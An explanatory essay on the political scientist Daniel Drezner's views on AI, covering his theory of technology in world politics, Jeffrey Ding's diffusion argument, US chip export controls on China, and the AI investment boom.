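# Daniel Drezner on AI hype, regulation and great-power politics

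## Drezner's career and his 2019 theory of technology in world politics

Daniel W. Drezner (born 1968) is an American political scientist and the Academic Dean of the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University in Massachusetts. His field is international political economy, the study of how states' power and politics affect trade, finance and technology, and are affected by them. The Fletcher School's profile *Daniel Drezner* lists his interests as economic statecraft, US grand strategy, the global political economy and power in world politics. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 1996 and taught at the universities of Colorado and Chicago before moving to Fletcher in 2006. He has also worked for the US Treasury and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. He became Academic Dean in July 2025. *What My New Job Means For Drezner's World*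 explains that he manages the faculty and the curriculum but does not run the school. He still held the post in August 2026, when he wrote *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* (2026), an essay that mentions his unfinished work on a policy for students' use of AI.

Drezner's books cover economic coercion (*The Sanctions Paradox*, 1999), the power of large states over international regulation (*All Politics Is Global*, 2007), the response to the 2008 financial crisis (*The System Worked*, 2014) and the modern market in public ideas, in which wealthy patrons have great influence (*The Ideas Industry*, 2017). He has also written *Theories of International Politics and Zombies* (2011) and a book on Donald Trump's first presidency, *The Toddler in Chief* (2020). Since 2022 he has published a newsletter, "Drezner's World", after six years of writing for *Foreign Policy* and eight for the *Washington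 Post*. In its launch post, *Greetings and Salutations*, he promised short, quick entries and reserved the newsletter for ideas whose timing matters as much as their content. Most of his writing about AI appears there, so it is more commentary on the week's news than scholarship.

Drezner was writing about technology by 2001. In *State structure, technological leadership and the maintenance of hegemony*, published that year, he argued that centralized states are badly suited to fostering innovation, above all when they already lead the world in technology. When a central government picks the wrong policy, the mistake affects the whole country, and no region or city can reverse it. He published his broader theory in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

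### Two claims

In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) argues that new technology changes world politics and that the state of world politics also speeds up or slows down new technology. His other main claim is that every technological change redistributes wealth and disrupts society. It also changes what governments and firms want, and gives them an opening to build new norms and organizations that suit them.

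Political resistance to new technology connects the two claims. A new technology threatens people who earn a living from the old one, who then lobby their government to block it. A government with no serious rival abroad can give in at little risk, but one that fears falling behind has a reason to override the lobby. Too much fear also hurts innovation, because a state on the edge of destruction has to spend on weapons it can field this year rather than on research that may take a decade. Drezner therefore expects innovation to do best under moderate insecurity.

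Good evidence supports the lower half of that argument. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tracked twenty important technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few states held most of it. Milner and Solstad argue that this happens because a more competitive world makes falling behind more dangerous, so leaders become more willing to fight domestic interests that want to preserve the status quo. Those interests are powerful; in one earlier estimate that they cite, lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technology spreads.

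Milner and Solstad measured the adoption of technology, but Drezner's claim also covers invention. Most countries import nearly all of their technology, so the reasons Brazil or Poland bought telephones may do little to explain why Americans invented them. Milner and Solstad's finding that more competition goes with faster adoption also gives no reason, by itself, to think the effect reverses when competition becomes severe. They quote Stalin, who warned in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind and would "go under" unless it caught up in ten. That acute insecurity drove a forced rush to adopt foreign technology.

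The atomic bomb is also hard to reconcile with the argument, since scientists built it in the middle of a world war. A defender could respond that two oceans separated the United States from the fighting, while Britain, under direct attack, merged its own bomb project into the American one. But then "middling" starts to mean whatever level of danger the successful innovator happened to face. Researchers need a way to measure insecurity before they know who innovated.

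In Drezner's theory, states fund technology for prestige as well as out of fear. His example is Apollo, the American program to land people on the moon, which at its peak took 2.2 percent of all US federal spending. There was no commercial demand for moon landings, and their direct military value was small, but they showed the whole world that the United States could beat the Soviet Union at something very hard. Apollo seems to conflict with his 2001 argument, because it was a centralized project that worked. The two are compatible if one separates a single engineering goal, which a government can set and fund, from innovation across an economy, where nobody knows in advance what will succeed.

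### Sorting technologies by cost and use

If states, markets and prestige can all drive innovation, a technology's political effects should depend on which of them is driving it. Drezner sorts technologies into four kinds by the size of their civilian uses and the height of their fixed costs, meaning what someone must spend before using the technology at all, however much they use it afterwards.

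| | Large civilian uses | Few civilian uses or little private-sector interest |
|---|---|---|
| **High fixed costs** | Strategic tech: airliners, 5G networks | Prestige tech: nuclear weapons, crewed spaceflight |
| **Low fixed costs** | General purpose tech: the internet, drones | Public tech: vaccines |

The predictions about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to other firms, sectors and countries, follow from the two questions. High fixed costs slow diffusion because few can afford to enter. Civilian uses speed it up because private buyers and sellers spread the technology without a government push. General purpose tech should therefore spread fastest and prestige tech slowest. Strategic tech and public tech fall in between, for opposite reasons. Strategic tech such as airliners has plenty of customers, but hardly anyone can afford to start building it. Public tech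 such as a vaccine can be cheap to make but still need a government to fund it.

Vaccines show a weakness in the scheme. A vaccine is about as civilian as a technology can be, but it often lacks a profitable market. The columns of the table therefore track commercial interest, and "civilian uses" is only a rough proxy for it. The difference would matter for a technology that many people need and few can pay for, though it matters little for a bomb or an airliner.

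Drezner's "general purpose tech" also differs from "general-purpose technology" as economists and political scientists use the term. They mean innovations that transform most of an economy. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power*, give the steam engine, electricity and the computer as examples. Drezner's definition adds a condition about fixed costs, and a small drone can meet it without having much effect on the wider economy.

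### Nuclear weapons and the internet

Drezner tests the theory on two innovations from opposite corners of the table, and follows each through its effects on power, interests and norms.

Nuclear weapons sharply divided the states that had them from those that did not. The expense of acquiring them kept the number of nuclear states small, with only nine today, eight decades after the first test. The weapons confirmed the rank of the two superpowers, but they also gave a poor country such as North Korea a way to deter a rich one. The internet became available to everybody and gave firms, activists, criminals and small states abilities that only large organizations had before, even as American companies grew to dominate much of the business.

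The effect on interests differed just as much. Once two rivals could each destroy the other, both had a powerful reason to avoid fighting, whatever else divided them. The internet did not align governments' interests in this way. They all wanted the commerce it brought, but they disagreed about the information that came with it. Washington saw an open network as an asset, while Beijing and Moscow saw it as a threat to their regimes, and greater use of the internet did not bring those views closer.

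Norms for nuclear weapons and the internet followed states' interests. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a strong taboo against using one has developed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed countries without the bomb to run civilian reactors if international inspectors could check them. The internet has technical standards that work very well, but no comparable political settlement. Governments still dispute what counts as an unacceptable cyberattack and how far each may wall off its own network.

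Nuclear weapons, surprisingly, produced more cooperation among states than the internet did. The table helps explain why. Only a few governments have prestige tech, and they can bargain with each other. When a technology has spread to millions of private owners, a treaty between states binds only a fraction of the people who control it.

Another reason, not shown in the table, is that nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and from most of the armed forces. An inspector at a reactor learns about that country's nuclear program but very little about its tanks, aircraft or factories. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology, and West Germany joined the treaty. States accepted intrusive checks because they revealed little. An inspector with full access to a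 country's computer networks, by contrast, would see almost everything.

### Where AI falls

Drezner's 2019 article presents a theory of technology and discusses AI only briefly, so citing it as a theory of AI is inaccurate. Drezner wrote that AI "could eventually" become a general purpose technology, but he did not predict when that would happen or what governments would do about it.

For that remark, Drezner relied on Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Horowitz compared AI to "enabling" technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine, rather than to any particular weapon. The comparison establishes that AI has a great many uses, which answers only one of Drezner's two questions. It does not establish that the fixed costs are low. Electricity also has many uses, but power stations and grids are very expensive, even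 though a lamp is cheap.

Drezner did not apply his table to the kinds of AI system in use in 2026, but it is easy to do, and AI fits two of the cells. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, requires huge numbers of specialized chips, the electricity to run them and a staff of scarce experts, all before the first customer uses it. Frontier models also have large civilian uses. Both traits make them strategic tech, like airliners, and the table predicts that such technology will have only a handful of producers and spread slowly, and that governments will take a close interest in who produces it.

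Unlike training a model, running one has low fixed costs, because some developers publish finished models for anyone to download. The user doesn't pay for the training and needs only a suitable computer, owned or rented. The uses are just as wide, so running a model is general purpose tech, and the table predicts that it will spread quickly and that governments will struggle to stop it. A policy that assumes AI is hard to get and one that assumes it is everywhere could therefore both be right, the first about training models and the second about running them.

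Three things complicate this answer. First, AI can be expensive to use even when fixed costs are low, because every answer consumes computing power, and someone who wants millions of answers a day will need a great deal of hardware. Second, the two cells depend on each other. A downloadable model exists only because some organization paid to train it and then chose to give it away. If the developers with the best models stopped publishing them, the models that spread would fall further behind the frontier. Third, costs change. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), American innovations are unlikely to stay under exclusively American control for long, partly because information technology keeps getting cheaper. A university may be able to afford to train a model that only a giant company could have trained some years earlier. But the frontier will also have advanced by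 then, so the newest models can become more expensive to train while the price of any given level of ability falls.

Like AI, airliners and undersea internet cables have high fixed costs for the people who build them but low ones for the people who use them. Drezner's table works best once the reader has decided whether to apply it to making a technology or to using it, and for AI that choice changes the prediction.

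### Do societies adapt?

Drezner closes the article with the reassuring generalization that people adapt to technologies that at first look impossible to control. Nuclear weapons terrified the generation that first lived with them, but states found ways to limit the danger. In the 1990s the internet seemed entirely beyond government control, but governments reasserted themselves, as Drezner had already argued in a 2004 article on internet governance.

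The two main cases have a selection problem. If humanity had failed to adapt to nuclear weapons, there might be no one left to record the failure, and a sample of technologies that people survived will always make survival look normal. The adaptation was also slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came twenty-three years after Hiroshima and six years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It is hard to know how much humanity's survival owes to learning and how much to luck.

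Even the successes were partial, and they tended to stop where checking became difficult. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, begins in early 1963, when the Americans and Soviets were negotiating a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. Their main disagreement was over how many inspections a year each would allow on its own soil. They never resolved it, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground testing legal.

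Anti-satellite weapons are a harder case for Drezner because the American and Soviet governments tried to ban them and failed. The Carter administration set out in 1978 to negotiate a verifiable ban. Almost any spacecraft that can approach another can also ram it, so Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle among the forbidden weapons, and the Americans kept refusing. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections thorough enough to try would expose too many other secrets. Talks late in the decade also failed. Yet the two governments were capable of adapting, as they showed in 1987 by signing a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, so the failure was due to the technology.

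AI looks more like the satellites than the missiles. The same model can plan a delivery route or a bombing raid, and to tell which, an inspector would have to look deep inside systems that companies and armies guard closely. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise considers traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It suggests other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. This counts against arms control as a route to adaptation, but it does not refute Drezner, since such a cartel, if it could be built, would itself be an adaptation.

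A deeper problem is that "people adapt" has no deadline and no definition of failure, so almost any outcome short of catastrophe can pass for adaptation if one waits long enough. To be testable, the claim would have to define adaptation, for instance as the serious harms from a technology no longer growing within a generation of its wide use. A technology whose harms kept growing for longer than that, while governments tried and failed to agree on limits, would then count against the claim. So would a technology whose first great accident left nobody able to learn from it, which some people fear from AI.

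Drezner's own comparison also gives some reason for doubt. If AI becomes general purpose tech, as he thought it might, the closest case in the article is the internet, where cooperation was weak. Nuclear weapons, where cooperation succeeded, are in the opposite cell of his table. If training frontier models matters most, AI fits neither of his main cases and belongs instead under strategic tech, which he illustrated but did not study at length. Cooperation on strategic tech has a mixed record. Governments agreed on a common framework for civil aviation in 1944, before the first jet airliner flew, but they split over 5G, and several barred the Chinese supplier Huawei from their networks.

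## US–China competition over AI and the control of chips

In October 2025 Drezner reviewed *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. The review appeared in a roundtable in *Asia Policy*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), with three other reviews and a reply by Ding.

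### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding wants to explain power transitions, in which a rising state overtakes the leading one. Earlier scholars looked for the country that dominated the newest industries, which they called leading sectors. Ding argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. A general-purpose technology such as electricity can raise productivity in nearly every sector, so the country that puts it to use fastest and most widely gains most, even if another country invented it. A few brilliant scientists can make a discovery, but adapting it to particular factories and offices takes thousands of ordinary engineers. Ding calls the schools and training programs that produce them "skill infrastructure".

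In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany had the leading chemists and a famous chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding credits machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, and the American system of manufacturing with interchangeable parts. American firms used both across many industries, and productivity rose throughout the economy.

Ding applies the same reasoning to AI and judges the United States "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure" than China. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents but lags in software engineering and in companies' adoption of new technology. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby similarly says that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model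 first than on who puts AI to work across an economy. Counting the firms that use AI would test this only roughly, because a company that drafts emails with a chatbot would count the same as one that has reorganized its production around AI, though only the second is likely to become much more productive.

Ding uses "general-purpose technology" as economists do, not as Drezner's 2019 table does, so frontier models can qualify even though they are expensive to train.

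David Kang, another of the reviewers, doubts that America's success in holding off Japan in the 1990s is much of a guide to China. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the American economy, while Japan needed far more. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer than China has. Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, and China's is at about 65 percent. Ding's reply addresses China's current position but leaves open how far it could grow. At 65 percent, China's output per person is about a sixth of America's, which leaves far more room to catch up than Japan had.

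### Drezner's objections and Ding's replies

Drezner accepts much of Ding's argument. He agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, and he thinks the forecast about AI is valuable in itself. His objections are mostly about the theory's practical use.

Drezner first objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. A government can't prepare to spread a general-purpose technology if nobody can identify one until it has already transformed the economy. If green technology ended up more widely used than AI, spreading it would probably require different institutions. Ding answers that researchers do have early indicators. The economist Sergio Petralia, for instance, finds the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many classes of technology they fall into. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because patents accumulate only after inventors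 have begun applying the technology. For AI, though, early detection is probably good enough. Drezner wrote in *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post about the review, that strategists widely see AI as the most significant general purpose technology in decades.

Drezner also objects that if new technologies are slow to raise productivity, power transitions begin decades before anyone sees them, and politicians have little reason to plan that far ahead. He accepts that such lags are real. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the boom came only in the 1990s. Ding points to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, whose programs for training scientists and engineers are a long-term investment if the government carries them out in full. But the act may better support Drezner, because Congress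 put about $39 billion into incentives for chip manufacturing, a leading sector, and $200 million into a dedicated fund for the chip workforce. It authorized much more for science education but left the funding to later budgets.

Ding has a better answer, which is that leaders can also use a theory to learn what to avoid. The United States can stop turning away Chinese students who would add to its supply of AI engineers without having to predict the 2040s. He also has little sympathy for the complaint, writing that his job was to find out how technology changes the balance of power and that policymakers have their own job to do.

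Drezner's last objection is that Ding's theory is "devoid of politics". Even a productivity boom creates losers, and Ding says little about them or about the trade-offs a government faces in helping a technology spread. Ding agrees that this needs more work. He suggests that the policies that help diffusion most may have the weakest lobby, because their benefits are spread thinly over the whole economy, while a policy that favors one industry benefits a small group. He also suggests that decentralized systems of science and education may respond better to changing demand for skills, which is close to what Drezner argued about centralized states in 2001.

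This last objection is the most serious because it challenges Ding's forecast as well as its usefulness. A country could have the right engineers and still fail to spread AI because people who expect to lose from it obstruct it. Wei and Solingen, who also reviewed the book, cite the Trump administration's and Congress's efforts to block renewable energy as an example of such obstruction. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, describes a growing backlash against AI data centers at the time of that November's midterm elections. Drezner's 2019 theory predicts that governments override such resistance when they fear a foreign rival.

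### Chips as a chokepoint

Ding also complains that American policymakers still think in terms of leading sectors and are fixated on keeping new inventions from leaking to China. Their main tool is export controls on chips. But both training and running AI models require chips, so a shortage could also slow the diffusion inside China that Ding thinks matters most.

The controls are a case of what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponized interdependence. Much of the world's trade and finance runs through networks with a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what its rivals send through it, or cut them off. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, American officials searched for terrorists' money in the records of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under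 European sanctions. Drezner edited the book *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021) with Farrell and Newman. The German monthly Blätter cited it in an article about China's power over rare earths, metals that electronics makers need.

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It also applied the rules to many foreign-made chips, on the grounds that their makers use American technology.

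China has a hub of its own, because it refines most of the world's rare earths. According to Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, China used to restrict these exports informally, as it did to Japan in 2010, through unexplained delays that left observers unsure whether there was a policy. In October 2025 it announced formal rules that copied the American method and claimed authority over foreign-made chips containing Chinese-processed materials. It suspended the rules for a year the following month as part of a trade truce. Farrell and Newman write in *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the United States is now learning what it is like to have its own methods used against it.

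### The sanctions paradox

In his first book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner examines when economic pressure works. He argues that states sanction their adversaries most readily, but adversaries concede the least, and that both happen because each side expects more conflict.

A government that expects more disputes with a rival will accept some damage to its own economy from sanctions if the rival suffers more. It is more reluctant to sanction an ally, because it has less reason to care who loses more and so gives more weight to its own losses. The target also considers future disputes. An adversary fears more than an ally does that concessions will weaken it in the next dispute and invite new demands.

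Suppose sanctions would do the target 5 units of harm and conceding would do it 4. An ally concedes. An adversary also expects the concession to harm it in later disputes. If that adds 3 units, conceding does more harm than the sanctions, so the adversary endures them. The two Koreas behaved much like this. South Korea, which relied on American protection, canceled its purchase of a French plutonium extraction plant in 1976 under American pressure. North Korea has endured decades of sanctions and kept its nuclear weapons.

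Drezner published the book 23 years before the October 2022 controls, so what follows applies his argument to them and does not report his opinion of them. American policy fits the argument well. Washington expects a long rivalry with China, and it gave up some of Nvidia's sales because it thought China would lose more. China's response fits too, in that Beijing has retaliated and funded its own chip industry rather than offer major concessions to get the chips.

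The Biden administration's chip controls were meant to deny China a capability, not to win a concession. A sanction of the kind Drezner studied comes with a demand, and the target can end it by complying. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites his earlier description of export controls as a way to "degrade their battlefield capabilities" over time. China's refusal to give in is therefore not evidence that the controls failed. The better test is whether China has less computing power than it would have had without them, for long enough to matter.

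*Hard Then, Harder Now* compares these controls with those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. It was difficult to keep technology from the Soviet bloc, and it is more difficult to keep it from China, whose factories are part of the same supply chains as the West's.

Drezner's argument is relevant to denying China chips, though he did not write it for that purpose. A country that expects conflict has good reason to replace foreign supplies at almost any price, and an embargo confirms that expectation. Milton Mueller makes roughly this case in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He notes that Beijing set up a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024 and has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, and he concludes that the United States is building up the rival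 it fears. However, China started its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so they did not start its drive for self-reliance. They may have sped it up, as Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues.

The second Trump administration then made the chip export controls negotiable. In July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 percent share. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes the approval and argues against the sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found "mixed signals" in US policy, with the administration licensing H200 sales while Congress considered new limits on China's use of American chips abroad.

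Once the controls are something to trade, Drezner's argument predicts that China will concede little for their removal. The revenue shares fit this prediction because they come out of the American companies' sales and are not a concession by Beijing. The H20 decision is harder to explain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to a deal on rare earths, which suggests that the United States made a concession to an adversary under pressure. That would still be consistent with the theory if Trump's officials expected less conflict with China than Biden's had, because such a government should be more willing to make deals. But since it is too easy to infer what a government expected from what it did, a fair test would need separate evidence of those expectations, gathered before the decision.

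Drezner has been scornful of Trump's other attempts to win concessions through trade. He wrote in *The Circle Is Now Compete for U.S. Foreign Economic Policy* that Trump's first term disproved the slogan that trade wars are good and easy to win. He was no more hopeful about the new round of pressure on China in his 2025 post *The Trump Administration Is Just Grasping at Trade Policy Straws Now*. Those posts are about trade concessions, so they don't show what he thinks about denying China chips.

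### The rule on remote access

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that extends the controls on shipping chips to cover their use. Previously a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in a data center in, say, Malaysia, train a model on them over the internet and download it, without any restricted chip entering China. Rhodium Group reports that the rule closes this route, adds license requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

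Enforcement had been weak. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China (a large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt). Rhodium Group also recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department's export control bureau. The department blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November, after the story had become a scandal. A state can weaponize a hub only if it can make the hub's owner cooperate, and Nvidia has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars not to cooperate.

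Supporters of strict controls want them to go further. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls the new rules the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes but says significant ones remain. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes that China exploits.

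Rhodium Group has estimated the stakes by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad. Under a lenient policy, Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under a strict policy, the US government stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licenses.

| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
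|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient policy** | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| **Strict policy** | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The strict policy gives the United States a bigger lead in every column. Mueller is right that controls are self-defeating only if they push Chinese chipmaking from the slow path onto the fast one. In that case, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and the controls widen it for only a few years before then. If Chinese chipmaking would grow equally fast under either policy, the controls still help. The table doesn't show which is true, because it includes both slow and fast Chinese growth under each policy.

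The lenient policy has an advantage that the multiples don't measure. Washington can monitor a Chinese company that rents from an American cloud company, and can cut it off in a crisis. These are the two powers that Farrell and Newman describe, and Washington would lose both if it denied China all access. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, likewise argues for keeping China dependent on American technology. But this works only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent, and it has been steering them away from Nvidia.

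Supporters and skeptics of chip controls disagree less about what the controls can achieve than their rhetoric suggests. A letter defending them in The Wall Street Journal, *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), describes them as a "strategic speed bump", not a wall, and adds that the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, named chip controls as his company's biggest constraint. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, is more doubtful. He thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment in innovation at home. The case for controls therefore depends largely on how useful a delay of a few years would be.

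### Drezner on an AI race

The AI company Anthropic and many other advocates of strict controls think a few years could matter enormously, because AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help and the country that gets there first could gain a decisive lead. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic also wants tight controls because it considers such systems dangerous enough to justify slowing development in the United States, which it thinks the country can risk only if China slows down too. Huang and his allies instead expect AI to keep improving in the ordinary way.

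Ding's theory fits Huang's expectation better. If AI takes decades to change an economy, as electricity did, a lead of two or three years in building models will not matter much. But the lag could shrink, and the early lead could matter a great deal, if AI can do the work of the engineers who would otherwise have to spread it. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility in the roundtable, asking whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly.

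Drezner has come close to discussing an AI race but has not taken a side on the control of chips. In *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the economy best placed to develop and exploit AI "might be poised for hegemonic leadership". This description includes both inventing the technology and spreading its use.

In *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything* (2024), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Drezner criticizes American officials for continually adding threats to the national security list and hardly ever removing one. He attributes this to agencies wanting to keep their budgets and to voters punishing a president who played down a danger more than one who exaggerated it. Officials have panicked about losing their technological edge since the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, he writes, fearing first the Soviets, then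 Japan, then China. Lately they have worried about semiconductors, and for the rest of this decade "they will obsess about artificial intelligence". He does not evaluate chip controls in the essay, and he allows that AI may well become a critical threat.

The chip hawks could be right even though AI companies that want protection from Chinese competitors have an obvious interest in calling AI a security matter. One of the examples in Drezner's essay gives a reason not to dismiss security claims because of the interests behind them. Around 2000, officials began to describe HIV/AIDS as a threat to national security. He thinks they may have exaggerated, but the label helped raise money for a program credited with saving millions of lives.

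Drezner proposes sorting threats by urgency. He put terrorism and Russia among the immediate dangers, climate change among the long-term ones, and both AI and China's rise in between. In *Where Trump's National Security Strategy is Right* (December 2025), he praised the strategy for at least setting priorities but rejected most of them. By his test, good evidence that AI will soon build its successors unaided would make AI an immediate threat and strengthen the case for strict controls. His account of Washington also implies that controls adopted for a short emergency would probably outlast it.

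## AI hype, warnings of catastrophe and the market for ideas

Drezner is as wary of investors' excitement about AI as he is of Washington's growing list of threats. In late 2025, he discussed the investment boom in "Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence", a newsletter post that also covers his review of Ding.

### The bubble question

Most of the alarming material in the post comes from other people. Drezner quotes the economist Brad DeLong, who thought the US economy would probably be in recession without optimism about AI. He takes his figures from Gillian Tett, a Financial Times columnist, who wrote that ten loss-making AI start-ups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were together valued at close to $1 trillion, and that venture capitalists had put $161 billion into AI that year. Tett also cited the consultancy Bain's estimate that the industry would need about $2 trillion in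 revenue by 2030 to pay for its data centers.

Tett was especially worried about circular deals. If a chipmaker invests in an AI company, and the AI company spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, both can report growth even though no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a buyer. Tett compared these links to the ones between banks and insurers before the 2008 crash.

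She also compared the boom to a "cargo cult". The physicist Richard Feynman used the phrase for research that looks like science but lacks its substance. He was alluding to Melanesian islanders who were said to have built mock airstrips after the Second World War, hoping that planes full of goods would return. The comparison is a poor fit because AI models, unlike the mock airstrips, do work.

Drezner's view is milder. He writes that AI investment increasingly relies on debt, which raises fair questions about the credit markets. But he adds that Tett does not think AI is worthless, and that bubbles begin when investors overreact to something that has become more valuable. In the British railway mania of the 1840s, for example, many shareholders lost their money but the country kept the tracks. The South Sea Bubble of 1720 is a poor fit, because the company's trade was never worth much. An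 AI crash would leave less behind than the railway crash did, because chips go out of date within years while tracks last for decades.

Drezner's doubt is therefore about prices and timing. Suppose investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year. A profit of $100 that arrives in five years is worth about $62 today, and the same profit in fifteen years is worth about $24. The ten-year delay cuts the justified price by about 60 percent, even if AI earns as much in the end. Ding's theory, which Drezner summarizes in the same post, predicts delays of this kind. Someone who accepts it could think AI shares are overpriced and still expect AI to decide which country leads the world.

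The figures for late 2026 mostly strengthen the worry about prices. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Customers clearly want what it sells. But it also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a report that annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The growth rate matters more than the current gap. If revenue tripled every year, it would go from $50 billion to more than $1 trillion in three years, and Bain's figure for the whole industry would look attainable. That figure would not look attainable if growth stayed anywhere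 near the recent pace, but two months is too short to prove much.

The spending has also become harder to finance. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). This weakens one earlier reply to talk of a bubble, that these companies could pay for data centers out of their enormous profits.

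In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calculates that building data centers has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with DeLong's fear that AI optimism was all that stood between the United States and a recession. They don't forecast the damage from a crash, though, which could also spread through the debts that Drezner and Tett worry about. Furman calls the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large", which is bad news for investors who need profits soon but is about what Ding would expect at this stage.

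In an April 2026 column on Arab News, Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco ask what the world economy would have to look like for today's valuations to make sense. Part of the answer must be that AI companies keep a large share of the gains. If competition forces them to sell cheaply, their customers could get most of the benefit, and investors could lose money even if AI transforms the economy.

### Farrell on AI as governance

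Drezner ordered his three readings from near-term to lasting importance and put Henry Farrell last. In "AI as Governance", an article for the *Annual Review of Political Science*, Farrell treats AI as a technology for coordinating people, like markets and bureaucracies. In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, Sahay (2026) introduces an interview with Farrell by comparing such systems to a "lossy JPG", an image file that saves space by discarding detail.

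The price of wheat condenses what millions of people know about its supply and demand into one number. A benefits office reduces a family's troubles to a category on a form. A language model condenses a vast body of human writing into something that can answer questions. All three help people coordinate on a scale that no individual could manage, but they also lose information that may matter a great deal to someone. If officials start to rely on AI summaries of what citizens want, it will matter politically whose wants the summaries omit.

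The Farrell passage that Drezner quotes is cautious. Farrell allows that AI may have limited benefits or serious flaws, or that political opposition may stop it. He also says that new social technologies rarely have dramatic effects right away, and that AI's effects could take years or decades to appear. He complains that political scientists seldom study how technology affects the deep structure of government and the economy, and says this has to change. Drezner responds "Amen". He adds that American leaders have already relied on crude AI tools in making decisions, and he recommends the subject to doctoral students as a dissertation topic. He is endorsing a research program, which doesn't commit him to any prediction about how large the effects will be.

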